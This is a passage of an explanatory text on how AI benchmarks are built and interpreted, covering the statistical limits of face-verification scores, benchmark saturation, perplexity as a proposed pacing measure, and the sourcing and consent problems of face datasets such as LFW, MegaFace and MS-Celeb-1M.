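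*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* argues that no dataset can support a claim of general progress. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. Its rooms contain an arbitrary jumble, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Raji, Bender and colleagues think that general benchmarks are also presented as comprehensive but contain an arbitrary selection. GLUE's makers asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing or awkward file formats. ImageNet was supposed to map the whole world of objects, but 45% of its pictures came from the United States and only about 1% from China.

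Their objection concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. Until someone works out which skills make up "language understanding", nobody can check whether eight tasks cover them. They say a bigger benchmark would not help, just as more rooms would not make the museum complete. They would keep benchmarks for specific tasks with a clear purpose, and study broader abilities with methods such as audits, error analysis and tests that probe one skill at a time.

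Freiesleben and Zezulka accept much of the diagnosis but do not think the project is hopeless. People want to know whether a language model will help with thousands of different jobs, and nobody can build a benchmark for each one, so a more general measure would be useful. It would also need a theory of the ability in question, including how it relates to other abilities, and test items that the theory connects to that ability. They admit that psychologists have struggled for decades to meet these conditions for humans. It is also unclear whether theories of human thought apply to language models at all.

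Both sides think that a high average on a few convenient tasks is weak evidence of general ability. They disagree only about whether a better theory could ever justify inferring general ability from that average. Until someone produces such a theory, the safer claim is that a model does well on the tasks listed.

### What can 99.8% on LFW show?

Face verification is a narrow, well-defined task, so it avoids most of that dispute. Its best-known benchmark still supports much less than people have read into it. On LFW's 6,000 pairs, a system that scores 99.8% has made 12 mistakes. The uncertainty that comes from having only 6,000 pairs is the standard error:

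√(0.998 × 0.002 / 6,000) ≈ 0.0006, or 0.06 percentage points

An interval of about two standard errors on either side runs from roughly 99.7% to 99.9%. It contains the scores of all six methods that Wu and colleagues retrained, which range from 99.75% to 99.83%.

Comparing two systems on the same pairs is somewhat more precise, but it still does not establish the ranking. The best and worst of those six scores correspond to about 10 and 15 mistakes, so the two systems must disagree on at least five pairs, and only those pairs can tell them apart. The evidence for the better system is strongest if they disagree on exactly five and it is right on all of them. If the two systems were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and five tosses come out the same way once in 16 tries. Even this case falls short of the usual standard of evidence, which requires a result that would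 happen by chance at most once in 20 tries. A few mislabelled pairs could also change the order.

This limits Hardt's defence, since a ranking can be sound only if the gaps between scores are larger than the noise. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a case from sociology. In 2017 researchers submitted 160 models that used family surveys to predict how 15-year-olds were doing. When the organisers repeatedly redrew the test set at random, the model in first place for predicting school grades changed more than half the time.

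LFW is even weaker as a test of false matches. On its 3,000 pairs of different people, a system with a true FMR of 1 in 100,000 would make 0.03 false matches on average. The table shows how often a system would make no false matches, and what the same FMR would mean in a search of 10,000 people, using the formula from the first section.

| True FMR | Chance of no false match on LFW | Chance that a search for someone absent from a gallery of 10,000 returns a wrong person |
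|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 1% |

A perfect result on LFW's pairs of different people is therefore weak evidence that a system's FMR is below about 1 in 1,000. Systems that would perform very differently in a search can all get this result. The rules of thumb mentioned earlier call for at least ten or thirty false matches, so measuring an FMR of 1 in 100,000 would take one to three million pairs of different people. LFW's photographs could be combined into more than 87 million pairs, but the same people would keep recurring, as they do in IJB-C.

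### From the test set to the street

Most LFW photographs show public figures, usually facing the camera. Cameras in public places film people who are walking, looking down or standing in bad light, and the police want to find a few individuals among thousands of passers-by. Trials under these conditions have produced quite different results from tests on LFW.

In the winter of 2006 to 2007, the German federal police tested three face recognition systems at Mainz railway station, with 200 commuters who volunteered to play wanted persons. According to their report, *Foto-Fahndung* (2007), the systems recognised about 60% of the volunteers in daylight and 10% to 20% at night. Fussey and Murray (2019), in their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, examined six police operations that produced 42 matches they could assess.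 They could confirm only eight as correct. Officers did not check all the other people matched, so the true number may have been somewhat higher. By then, leading published methods scored about 99.8% on LFW.

Newer systems do much better. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports a trial for the British police in which a live system recognised 89% of the people it was looking for. It raised a false alarm for about one passer-by in 6,000 with 10,000 people on the watchlist, and about one in 60,000 with 1,000 on the list.

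Even with rates this good, the share of alerts that are correct also depends on how many wanted people walk past. Suppose 60,000 people pass the camera and ten of them are on the list. The system finds about nine. With the longer watchlist it also raises about ten false alarms, so more than half of its alerts point to the wrong person. With the shorter list, the same software raises about one false alarm, so nine alerts in ten are correct.

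The London figure of eight in 42 cannot be compared with 99.8% as an accuracy rate, because it depends on the length of the watchlist, the threshold and the makeup of the crowd as well as the quality of the software. But it is close to what police need to know when they decide whether to stop someone. A verification benchmark leaves out the watchlist and the crowd, so no score on it can settle that decision. Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher quoted in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, similarly says that 80% accuracy may be enough for sorting irises but not for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones.

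### How quickly do tests wear out?

A test also stops being useful for comparing the best systems once they approach a perfect score. Researchers call this saturation, and it has happened to MNIST and LFW. Hardt notes that systems kept improving on ImageNet for nearly a decade, but recent tests have saturated much sooner.

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a problem report from a real software project, then runs the project's automatic tests to check the model's repair. It was for a time the standard measure of programming skill, but OpenAI withdrew its support in February 2026. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Prior exposure raises the score while faulty tests lower it, so nobody could simply subtract a correction and keep using the number.

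ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. It stopped being useful for measuring further progress because models became good at it. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

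Which company was ahead depends on the test setup. GPT-6.2 Astra got its perfect score with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that it scored 70.3% on the standard setup, while his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Both results are far above those from March.

Benchmark makers usually respond with harder questions. Hardt sees a limit to this, because models are beginning to outperform the people who write and mark the tests. Other models could serve as judges, but they are biased in their own favour. Hardt writes that when the models under test are at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-marked answers would.

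### Perplexity as a yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the best way to follow progress in AI is to measure how well a model predicts text, a measure that does not depend on exam questions. He reasons that the many techniques used to build AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining, the stage in which developers train a model to predict a very large body of text.

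The measure works as follows. The model reads a text that it has not seen in training, and before each token (a word or piece of a word) it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always guessing among four equally likely options. Lower is better, and perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity.

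OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen portion of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

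Pachocki wants developers to agree on safety limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to train past a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specified milestone. The measurements would then be used to make decisions about models, so in validity theory it also matters how companies would behave once a limit was in force.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, offers to work on shared measures, and calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but considers it an inadequate basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results on tasks such as writing code and solving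 science problems. Much of a model's capability comes from this stage. A limit on pretraining would also give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

OpenAI's record supports the first objection. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have stopped the larger GPT-4.5, but hardly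 anything else that OpenAI released before the end of 2025.

Companies could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Because the model assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity is infinite, although it may be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but subtler versions might go unnoticed, and it might sometimes be unclear whether a change in training counts as gaming.

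Pachocki acknowledges that results are hard to compare between companies, partly because models cut text into tokens differently. A model with longer tokens has to guess more at each step, so its loss per token is higher for the same skill. He also concedes that nobody knows how low perplexity can go or which dangerous capabilities a given value implies. OpenAI had little unseen text to test on, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the sudden acceleration might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that, and thinks the numbers are most useful for following one company's models over time. This is a form of ranking, which is also what older benchmarks turned out to do most reliably.

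Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway. They think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared dataset, and that companies could amend a flawed standard once it existed. A limit would also restrict more now than in 2023, because pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3. They do find it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems without ever crossing the limit. They think later limits could fill this gap. They would be much more in favour of the proposal if it also restricted the search for better training methods, which companies could otherwise discover and store up while the limit held. Such methods could leak to rivals, or let a company that broke the limit catch up very quickly.

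## Where did the faces in the benchmarks come from?

A face benchmark needs photographs of people, usually thousands of them, whereas a perplexity test needs only text that the model has not seen. In the 1990s researchers mostly got the photographs by inviting people to sit for a camera, but twenty years later they mostly copied pictures from the web.

The broadest account of this change is Raji and Fried's survey of 133 face datasets dating from 1976 to 2019. They covered still photographs available online and left out video, infrared images, 3D scans and drawings. For each period, they looked at what tasks the datasets served, where the pictures came from, how the makers shared the datasets and how often other researchers cited them. The records were uneven, and a dataset's website and paper sometimes gave different numbers of images.

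Together the datasets hold 145,143,610 images of 17,733,157 people, but a few very large datasets account for much of both totals. Celeb-500K has 50 million of the images, about a third. NIST's test collection has 14.4 million of the people, or 81%. The total for people may also count someone once for every dataset they appear in, and famous people appear in many.

Raji and Fried divide the history into four periods.

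| Period | What opened it | Datasets | Images in the smallest and largest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–1995 | The first attempt to match faces by computer | 5 | 56 and 14,126 |
| 1996–2006 | FERET, a US government dataset | 37 | 120 and 121,589 |
| 2007–2013 | LFW | 33 | 154 and 750,000 |
| 2014–2019 | DeepFace, Facebook's neural network | 45 | 642 and 50,000,000 |

The counts are only a rough guide. They add up to 120 datasets rather than 133, and the largest dataset in the first row has the same number of images as FERET, which Raji and Fried place in the second period.

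The share of datasets whose subjects had consented fell from over 86% in the second period to 8.7% in the fourth, according to Biometric Update's *Datasets behind face biometrics reveal fields’ ethical backslide*. The Hustle, a business newsletter, describes the same 8.7% as the share that came from photo shoots, which had supplied all the data in the first period. The two measures differ slightly because some makers also paid people to send in their own pictures. But the percentages correspond to about 32 of 37 datasets in the second period and four of 45 in the fourth, so reclassifying a few datasets would not change the trend.

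### Posed photographs

Woody Bledsoe, whose character reader did badly on the Bell Labs data, was also the first to try matching faces by computer. In 1964, with money from an undisclosed intelligence agency, he set out to match a photograph of a person to one in a book of mugshots. He reduced each face to a list of distances between its features and could process only about 40 pictures an hour.

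Researchers who followed him had to recruit models, hire photographers, control the lighting and mark the features by hand. This was expensive, and the datasets stayed small. A 1988 collection of facial expressions shows four people.

FERET, short for Face Recognition Technology, was the first large face benchmark. US officials had become interested in faces because a camera can identify people without their participation, and the Department of Defense and NIST put $6.5 million into the project. Between August 1993 and July 1996, the team photographed people in 15 sessions, using the same set-up each time. The benchmark began with 2,413 images of 856 people and grew to 14,126 images of 1,199 people. Researchers could get the images on request. FERET has 8,126 citations, more than any other dataset in the survey.

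Papers on posed datasets from these years often record that the subjects gave informed consent. NIST began testing commercial products in 2000 with the Face Recognition Vendor Test, and its report described the subjects as unpaid volunteers "who had been briefed on the purpose of their participation". The first test used 13,872 images of about 1,462 people. By 2013 the test used 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people, and the photographs came from government files instead of volunteers.

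Systems from this period often failed outside the studio. Changes in lighting, pose or age could hide the features they relied on, as could glasses or a scarf. Researchers wanted photographs with this variety, and many were available on the web.

### News photographs and LFW

*Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created “In the Wild”* (Harvey, 2021) reports that Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) started from an older collection of half a million captioned pictures from Yahoo News. Adam Harvey is an artist and researcher who runs Exposing.ai, which traces where face datasets come from and who uses them. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts used a program to find the faces in the news photographs, and published the resulting dataset in 2007. The people in it had been photographed for the news and had not posed for a face recognition test.

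LFW contains 5,749 people, but only 1,680 of them have two or more images. The other 4,069 have one photograph each, so they can appear only in pairs that show different people. All the pairs that test whether a system recognises the same person again therefore come from 29% of the people. Some later descriptions of LFW, including the one by Raji and Fried, mistakenly give 1,680 as the total number of people.

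LFW cost far less than a photo shoot and had much more varied pictures, so other researchers copied the method. They took faces from Google Images, YouTube and Flickr, and more than a dozen later datasets used the phrase "in the wild" in their names. One team extended LFW by searching for words such as "baby" and "teenager", which added children to a collection of mostly adults.

Judging by its origins, LFW was not intended for the security services, but it later received money from the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency.

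### Why deep learning needed more faces

In 2014 Facebook's researchers trained DeepFace on about four million profile photographs of more than 4,000 people. It scored 97.35% on LFW, close to human performance, and cut the error of the best earlier system by 27%. Other groups switched to neural networks, and the average dataset in the survey grew from about 46,000 images in the third period to 2.6 million in the fourth.

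Earlier methods compared features that people had designed, such as Bledsoe's distances. A neural network learns its own features from its training photographs. It needs many pictures of each person to learn which differences to ignore, such as lighting or age, and pictures of many people to learn which differences distinguish one person from another. Raji and Fried call the number of pictures per person depth and the number of people breadth.

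Google trained its FaceNet system on more than 500 million photographs of over 10 million people, but kept the photographs private. The largest public training set in 2015, CASIA-WebFace, had about 500,000 images of 10,575 celebrities. Academics who wanted to compete had to find photographs elsewhere.

The evidence that more data helped came partly from a contest. *The MegaFace Benchmark* (Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues, 2015) reported that systems with larger training sets tended to do better when searching a large gallery. The relation was loose, though, as a system that the Russian company NTechLab trained on 18 million photographs compared favourably with Google's on pictures of celebrities, although Google had used at least 27 times as many.

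Bigger datasets were also harder to check. Raji told Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review, "You just can’t keep track of a million faces" (*This is how we lost control of our faces*, 2021).

### MegaFace and the Flickr photographs

The MegaFace team at the University of Washington wanted a gallery of a million people. There are not enough celebrities for that, so the team turned to Flickr. In 2014 Yahoo had released about 100 million Flickr photographs and videos that their owners had uploaded under Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a work on certain conditions.

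From each of 500,000 Flickr accounts, the software took the first photograph with a face larger than 50 by 50 pixels and collected every face that large in it. It then did the same with each user's second such photograph, and so on. The team assumed that faces from different accounts, or from one group photograph, usually belonged to different people. Because the face-finding program could be wrong up to 20% of the time, they collected 1,296,079 faces, then removed the blurry ones and those that failed a stricter check.

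The test part of MegaFace has 1,027,060 photographs of an estimated 690,572 people. Their identities are unknown, and the test does not need them. Their faces serve as distractors, filling the gallery of photographs that a system searches for a celebrity from a different dataset. Systems that scored above 95% on LFW put the right person first in only 35% to 75% of searches once the gallery held a million distractors.

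The team later added a larger training part, and many descriptions mix up the two. According to Harvey's *MegaFace* (2021), the training part has 4,753,320 faces of 672,057 people, from 3,311,471 photographs in 48,383 Flickr accounts. That is about 14 people per account, so most of them cannot have uploaded the photographs and chosen the licences themselves. Harvey also found that all the licences required credit to the photographer, which MegaFace did not give, and that 69% of the photographs had licences that prohibited commercial use.

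The University of Washington reported in 2016 that more than 300 research groups were working with MegaFace, a set of pictures that researchers had gathered to compare algorithms. The *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill later used a public records request to find out who had asked for it. Those outside universities included the US defence contractor Northrop Grumman, the Turkish police, the Danish national police, and Hoan Ton-That, the head of Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to the police. Their requests for the pictures do not show what they did with them.

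### MS-Celeb-1M and the IJB sets

In 2016 Microsoft researchers published MS-Celeb-1M, which started from a list of a million names. For the first 100,000, they gathered about ten million images from the web, roughly 100 per name. The other 900,000 were people whom systems were eventually supposed to recognise. Because a search for a name also turns up pictures of other people, researchers later made MS1MV2 and MS1MV3, the cleaned versions mentioned above.

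Microsoft used the word "celebrity" loosely. Most people in the dataset are American and British actors, but Harvey also found journalists, academics and activists on the target list. Some were prominent critics of surveillance, including Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote a well-known book on the subject, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald. A name on the list shows that Microsoft chose that person as someone for computers to recognise, but doesn't prove that it distributed their photographs. There is no sign that the company asked their permission.

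The US government also moved to web photographs. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, organised a series of contests that NIST ran from 2015 to 2017. Researchers ran their systems on images from NIST and sent back the output for scoring. The three datasets, IJB-A, IJB-B and IJB-C, grew from 500 people to 3,531. IJB-C has 138,000 face images and 11,000 videos of celebrities and internet personalities, all from the web.

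Exposing.ai has tried to measure how many of the photographs came from each kind of source. Harvey's *Transnational Flows of Face Recognition Image Training Data* (2021) counted more than 24 million photographs in 30 public datasets that researchers had collected without explicit consent. Search engines supplied over 15 million, Flickr over 5.8 million, the film site IMDb over 2.5 million and surveillance cameras nearly 500,000. Embassies, mostly American, had posted at least 8,428 of the photographs. The full set shows about a million people.

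### Cameras on a campus and in a café

Camera footage is a small share of the total, but it includes people who had not posted a picture anywhere. In 2016 a researcher at Duke University in North Carolina published DukeMTMC (multi-target, multi-camera). Eight cameras recorded students on campus as they walked between lectures. The dataset has more than 14 hours of video (over two million frames) showing about 2,000 people. It was made for tracking a person from camera to camera, often by build and clothing when the face is too small to recognize.

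Researchers at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs photographed more than 1,700 students and staff during 2012 and 2013 for a face recognition benchmark. They pointed a camera with an 800 mm telephoto lens out of an office window and programmed it to take pictures between classes. IARPA and the US military helped pay for the work. Harvey notes that the students could not have known about the camera.

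The Brainwash dataset came from a café in San Francisco. In October and November 2014, a researcher at Stanford University collected 11,917 images from the café's public livestream to teach software to find people's heads in a crowded room.

Harvey traced who had used these datasets by collecting the papers that cited them. He read each paper, kept only those whose authors would have needed to download the images, and mapped the authors' institutions. For DukeMTMC he found more than 100 papers, with over twice as many citations from China as from the United States. Some of the papers came from the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military. Others came from SenseTime and SenseNets, two companies that have supplied technology for monitoring Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. Researchers at the same military university had also used the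 Brainwash images in several projects.

The method can show that someone used a dataset, but not that it made a particular product work. It also misses companies and agencies that publish nothing, so the real number of users is probably higher. Counts by country partly reflect where research on tracking people takes place. Harvey's findings, some of them published jointly with the *Financial Times*, led Duke, Stanford and Microsoft to stop distributing their datasets, but copies stayed in use.

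### The photographs behind NIST's tests

NIST does not publish most of its test images, so nobody can trace their use in the same way, but its reports name the sources. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) lists visa photographs, mugshots and images of child exploitation, and *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) included all three. The latest edition in March 2024 used visa photographs, mugshots and pictures from border crossings, according to ID Tech Wire's *Megvii, Middle Eastern Firms Crowd Top Rankings in NIST’s Latest FRTE Report* (2024).

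The visa photographs show people from more than 100 countries, according to NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2019). Letters released under freedom of information law show how NIST got such pictures. The U.S. Department of State (2005) had already agreed to give NIST fingerprints from visa applicants when NIST's Patrick Grother asked for photographs as well in December 2010. He wanted to compare commercial algorithms and study how their accuracy varied with age and between populations.

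American law makes visa records confidential and allows their use only for administering or enforcing US laws. In April 2011 the State Department decided that NIST's tests fell under that exception. It required that only trained staff who needed the images could see them, and that NIST not pass them on without the department's consent. It did not require anyone to ask the applicants. NIST accepted these conditions in August.

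The mugshots come from law enforcement. The Multiple Encounter Dataset, for example, contains photographs from the FBI of people who had been arrested but not yet tried, and of people who had since died. Black people appear in 47.5% of the photographs but make up 12.6% of the US population.

NIST also released a smaller public set, Special Database 18, with 3,248 mugshots of 1,573 people. Beautiful Public Data's *Special Database 18* (2023) found that 175 of the people were minors, and that NIST had kept the set for decades until the site asked about it. NIST described the people as having criminal records. When a reporter asked whether that meant a conviction or only an arrest, NIST deferred to the FBI, according to The Markup (2023). The set seems to have been intended for software that tells mugshots from passport photographs, not for training face recognition.

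Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont brought these sources to wider attention in a *Slate* article that drew on public documents and freedom of information requests. They objected that the government was testing its systems on immigrants, abused children and the dead, none of whom had consented. beSpacific's *Government Is Using Most Vulnerable People to Test Facial Recognition Software* reprints a passage in which they wrote that anyone might end up helping the industry "during moments of extraordinary vulnerability". They did not think more diverse datasets would solve this. They wanted stricter regulation, written with help from advocates for immigrants and children, and argued that NIST was the wrong body to write it.

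Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* includes a reply from NIST's spokesperson, Jennifer Huergo, who said that other agencies had collected the data in the course of their own work and that NIST had used it in line with the rules for research on human subjects. She said the child exploitation images had never left the Department of Homeland Security and were used to find out whether face recognition could help the department's investigators with such cases.

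The reply answers the worry that NIST was passing around pictures of abused children, but not the complaint about consent, because it concerns who held the images and which rules applied. The case for using the images is strongest for the child exploitation test, because the victims could hardly be asked and a system that fails on such pictures would be no use for finding victims. The case is weaker for visa applicants, whom officials could have told about the tests on the application form.

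There is also a scientific reason for using government files. A border agency needs to know how software performs on border photographs, which it cannot learn from tests on LFW or studio photographs. NIST says one purpose of its evaluations is to find the gaps and limitations of current systems. Raji and Fried, who are critical of much else in the field, say that NIST's reports are among the most complete in describing where images came from. Even so, someone who applied for an American visa cannot learn from those reports whether their photograph is in the test.

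## Did the people pictured agree, and does the law require it?

Most of the people in public face datasets did not know that researchers had their photographs. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2020) lists seven prominent public training sets released between 2014 and 2018, including CASIA-WebFace, MS-Celeb-1M, MegaFace and VGGFace2. None of the teams behind these sets obtained informed consent, which is agreement from people who know how others will use their data and what the risks are.

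Dataset makers and their defenders have given four reasons for not asking the people pictured for consent: the photographs were already public, a licence allowed reuse, the people were celebrities, and the pictures were only for research. Each might make consent unnecessary, but none means that the people agreed.

### Public photographs

Anyone could look at a picture on Flickr or Yahoo News, so a researcher who copied it revealed nothing secret. This is a reasonable defence for press photographs of public events and for pictures that people posted of themselves for strangers to see. For similar reasons, American rules on research with human subjects largely exempt studies that reuse publicly available information, so a university researcher could copy faces from the web without asking anyone and still comply.

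The argument that publishing a picture implies consent to its use is weaker when someone else published it, as a friend, a relative or a stranger did for most of the people in MegaFace's training set. Researchers filmed the students at Duke and in Colorado, so those students had not published the images at all.

Letting strangers see a photograph is also different from letting them measure the face in it. Face recognition software turns the face into a template, which it can use to find the same person in other pictures. Under both Illinois and EU law, an ordinary photograph is not in itself biometric data, but a scan of the face in it can be.

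### Creative Commons licences

MegaFace and IBM's Diversity in Faces both took their pictures from YFCC100M, a collection of Creative Commons photographs from Flickr that Yahoo introduced in *YFCC100M* (2015). Diversity in Faces, released in 2019, contained about a million faces. When journalists criticised IBM for scraping, a blogger replied in HealthBlawg's *IBM’s Facial Recognition Database* (2019) that the photographs "were licensed". Both descriptions are accurate, because IBM's software automatically copied licensed photographs from a website.

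The licence covers only copyright, which normally belongs to the photographer. Tim Janecyk, whose photos are in IBM's dataset, took pictures of people on the streets of Chicago and did not know most of their names. He could let others copy his photos but could not consent on behalf of the people in them. Ryan Merkley, then head of Creative Commons, said in March 2019 that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy", in a statement that Dulhanty and Wong quote.

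Dataset makers did not always follow the licences either. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues wanted MegaFace to be "free of licensing restrictions", yet it left out the credits that its photographs' licences required. In *Creative Commons Biometrics*, Harvey (2022) blames a widespread belief that Creative Commons material is free for any purpose. The makers of YFCC100M had described their dataset as "free and legal to use". By Harvey's count, at most 2.3% of the photographs on Flickr in early 2022 had a Creative Commons licence or were in the public domain, and about 97% of those had at least one condition.

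Harvey also argues that anyone who follows the licence may break biometric privacy law, because the licence requires credit and giving credit attaches a name to a face. This conflict is probably narrower than Harvey suggests, because the credit names the photographer, who is often not the person in the picture. It is strongest for self-portraits and family albums.

### Celebrities

Fortune (2019) reported that many people in MS-Celeb-1M were not celebrities and did not know they were included. The dataset's name implies that its subjects had already accepted public attention. That assumption is somewhat reasonable for film stars, whose faces millions of people can recognise without software.

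Some of the people pictured depended on an online presence for their work. Harvey's *Microsoft Celeb* (2021) counts 798 people in the dataset whose Wikipedia descriptions contain the word "journalist", with 69,219 images between them. The dataset also includes 101 images of Manal al-Sharif, a women's rights activist. Microsoft's longer list of names, which came without pictures, includes Julie Brill, a former US official whose job included protecting consumers' privacy.

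Journalists are less than 1% of the people in the dataset, but recognition can harm them more than it harms an actor, because it can reveal whom they meet. In 2021 the research firm IPVM found documents about a Chinese system for tracking foreign journalists by face. Huawei, one of the companies building it, had also used MS-Celeb-1M in published research, though no evidence shows that the dataset was used in that system. Being well known enough to have a Wikipedia page is a poor sign that someone would accept the risk of being tracked.

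### Research use

Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that the MS-Celeb-1M site "was intended for academic purposes", and its terms allowed only non-commercial research. A Beijing company, OrionStar, won Microsoft's 2017 contest on the dataset and advertised the result in a press release. Dulhanty and Wong point out that companies' research departments also cited MS-Celeb-1M, and that it is hard to separate their findings from product improvements.

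Benchmarks make it especially hard to separate research from commercial use, because buyers and sellers use them to compare products. Harvey's *MegaFace Dataset* quotes the MegaFace team asking how someone building an application would know which algorithm to "implement or buy". IBM gave Diversity in Faces only to people who confirmed they would use it for non-commercial research. Court records show that within weeks of its release, a Microsoft contractor had filled in the form and downloaded the dataset to help compare face recognition products, one of which Microsoft was considering acquiring.

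The research argument is stronger when nobody tries to identify the people pictured. A Microsoft intern who downloaded the same dataset that month wanted to study how people's judgements of whether two faces match depend on perceived race, skin tone and gender. Requiring signed consent forms from a million strangers for such a study would be harsh. But the restriction to research has to hold after the maker shares the dataset, and for the datasets described here it often did not.

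### Are people in a training set easier to find?

Dulhanty and Wong tested whether being in a training set has a practical effect on the people in it. They used a network built with ArcFace, a leading open-source method, and trained on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M with about 5.2 million images of 93,431 people. They took test photographs from VGGFace2, another collection of celebrities. By matching names, they found that 5,902 of its people were in the training set and 3,229 were not. They drew 500 men and 500 women at random from each group, with 50 photographs of each person.

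The researchers used MegaFace's million distractors as the gallery. For each person, they added one of that person's 50 photographs to the gallery, searched with each of the other 49, and recorded where the added photograph ranked. They repeated this for all 50 photographs, which makes 2.45 million searches per group.

| Where the right photograph ranked | People in the training set | People not in it |
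|---|---|---|
| First | 79.71% | 75.73% |
| In the top 10 | 90.82% | 86.58% |
| In the top 100 | 92.72% | 89.22% |

Inclusion in the training set improved the model's accuracy at identifying people by about four percentage points. At first rank, the gain was 6.8 points for women (80.93% against 74.17%) and 1.2 points for men (78.50% against 77.30%). Dulhanty and Wong suggest that the model was trained on fewer women and so generalised less well to new ones, but they could not check this because they lacked complete gender labels for the training set.

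They tested one model and one training set, and had no labels for skin type. People missing from MS-Celeb-1M may also be less famous and have poorer photographs, which would lower their scores whatever the model had learned. Both collections came from the web, so some test pictures may have been in the training data, which would raise the scores of the people included. But matching by name can miss people, and anyone placed in the wrong group would make the gap look smaller.

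The experiment also used no threshold, and the right photograph was always in the gallery. Leaks between training and test data had far larger effects in the later tests by Dai and colleagues at strict thresholds, so four points may understate the effect of inclusion in some settings.

Even so, the right-hand column matters more for the argument about consent. The system picked out people it had never seen from a million others about three times in four. Refusing to be in the training set would have given someone little protection, because the network learns from some people's faces how to recognise other people. Being in the gallery exposes a person most, since a search can't find someone who is not in it. The objection to training on people's faces without asking therefore rests less on any extra risk to them than on their right to refuse to help build a technology they may oppose.

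### What researchers thought

In 2020 *Nature* surveyed 480 researchers in face recognition, computer vision and AI. Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say* reports that 193 of them, or 40%, thought researchers should get specific informed consent from the people in their images. Others thought complying with an image's licence was enough.

People had firmer opinions about sensitive research. Of those surveyed, 71% said that studies of vulnerable populations are or may be unethical, while about a quarter accepted them with consent. More than 40% would require informed consent for research that infers traits such as ethnicity or sexual identity, and about 15% would not allow such research. Just under half said that face recognition research should require approval from an ethics board, though far fewer were confident that these boards could review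 it adequately.

Two-thirds of the respondents worked in Europe or North America, so the survey is weaker evidence of opinion in China, where much of the research on these datasets took place. People who agree to answer questions about ethics may care more about ethics than their colleagues do. If so, 40% is probably too high, and collecting faces without asking had more support in the field than the survey results suggest.

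### IBM's Diversity in Faces

Diversity in Faces had a better purpose than most face datasets. Companies' systems were making more mistakes on women and on people with darker skin, and IBM's researchers wanted a way to measure how varied a set of faces is, beyond counting ages, sexes and skin colours. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) describe how they made the dataset.

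They started with the 100 million items in YFCC100M. Their software checked that each photograph was still online and had a Creative Commons licence, then looked for faces. It dropped black-and-white and blurred pictures, faces smaller than 50 by 50 pixels, and faces turned well away from the camera, which left about 0.97 million. It then placed 68 points on each face, such as at the corners of the eyes, and used them to calculate distances and ratios, such as the width of the nose divided by its height. Other measures covered symmetry, contrast, skin colour, and estimated age and gender.

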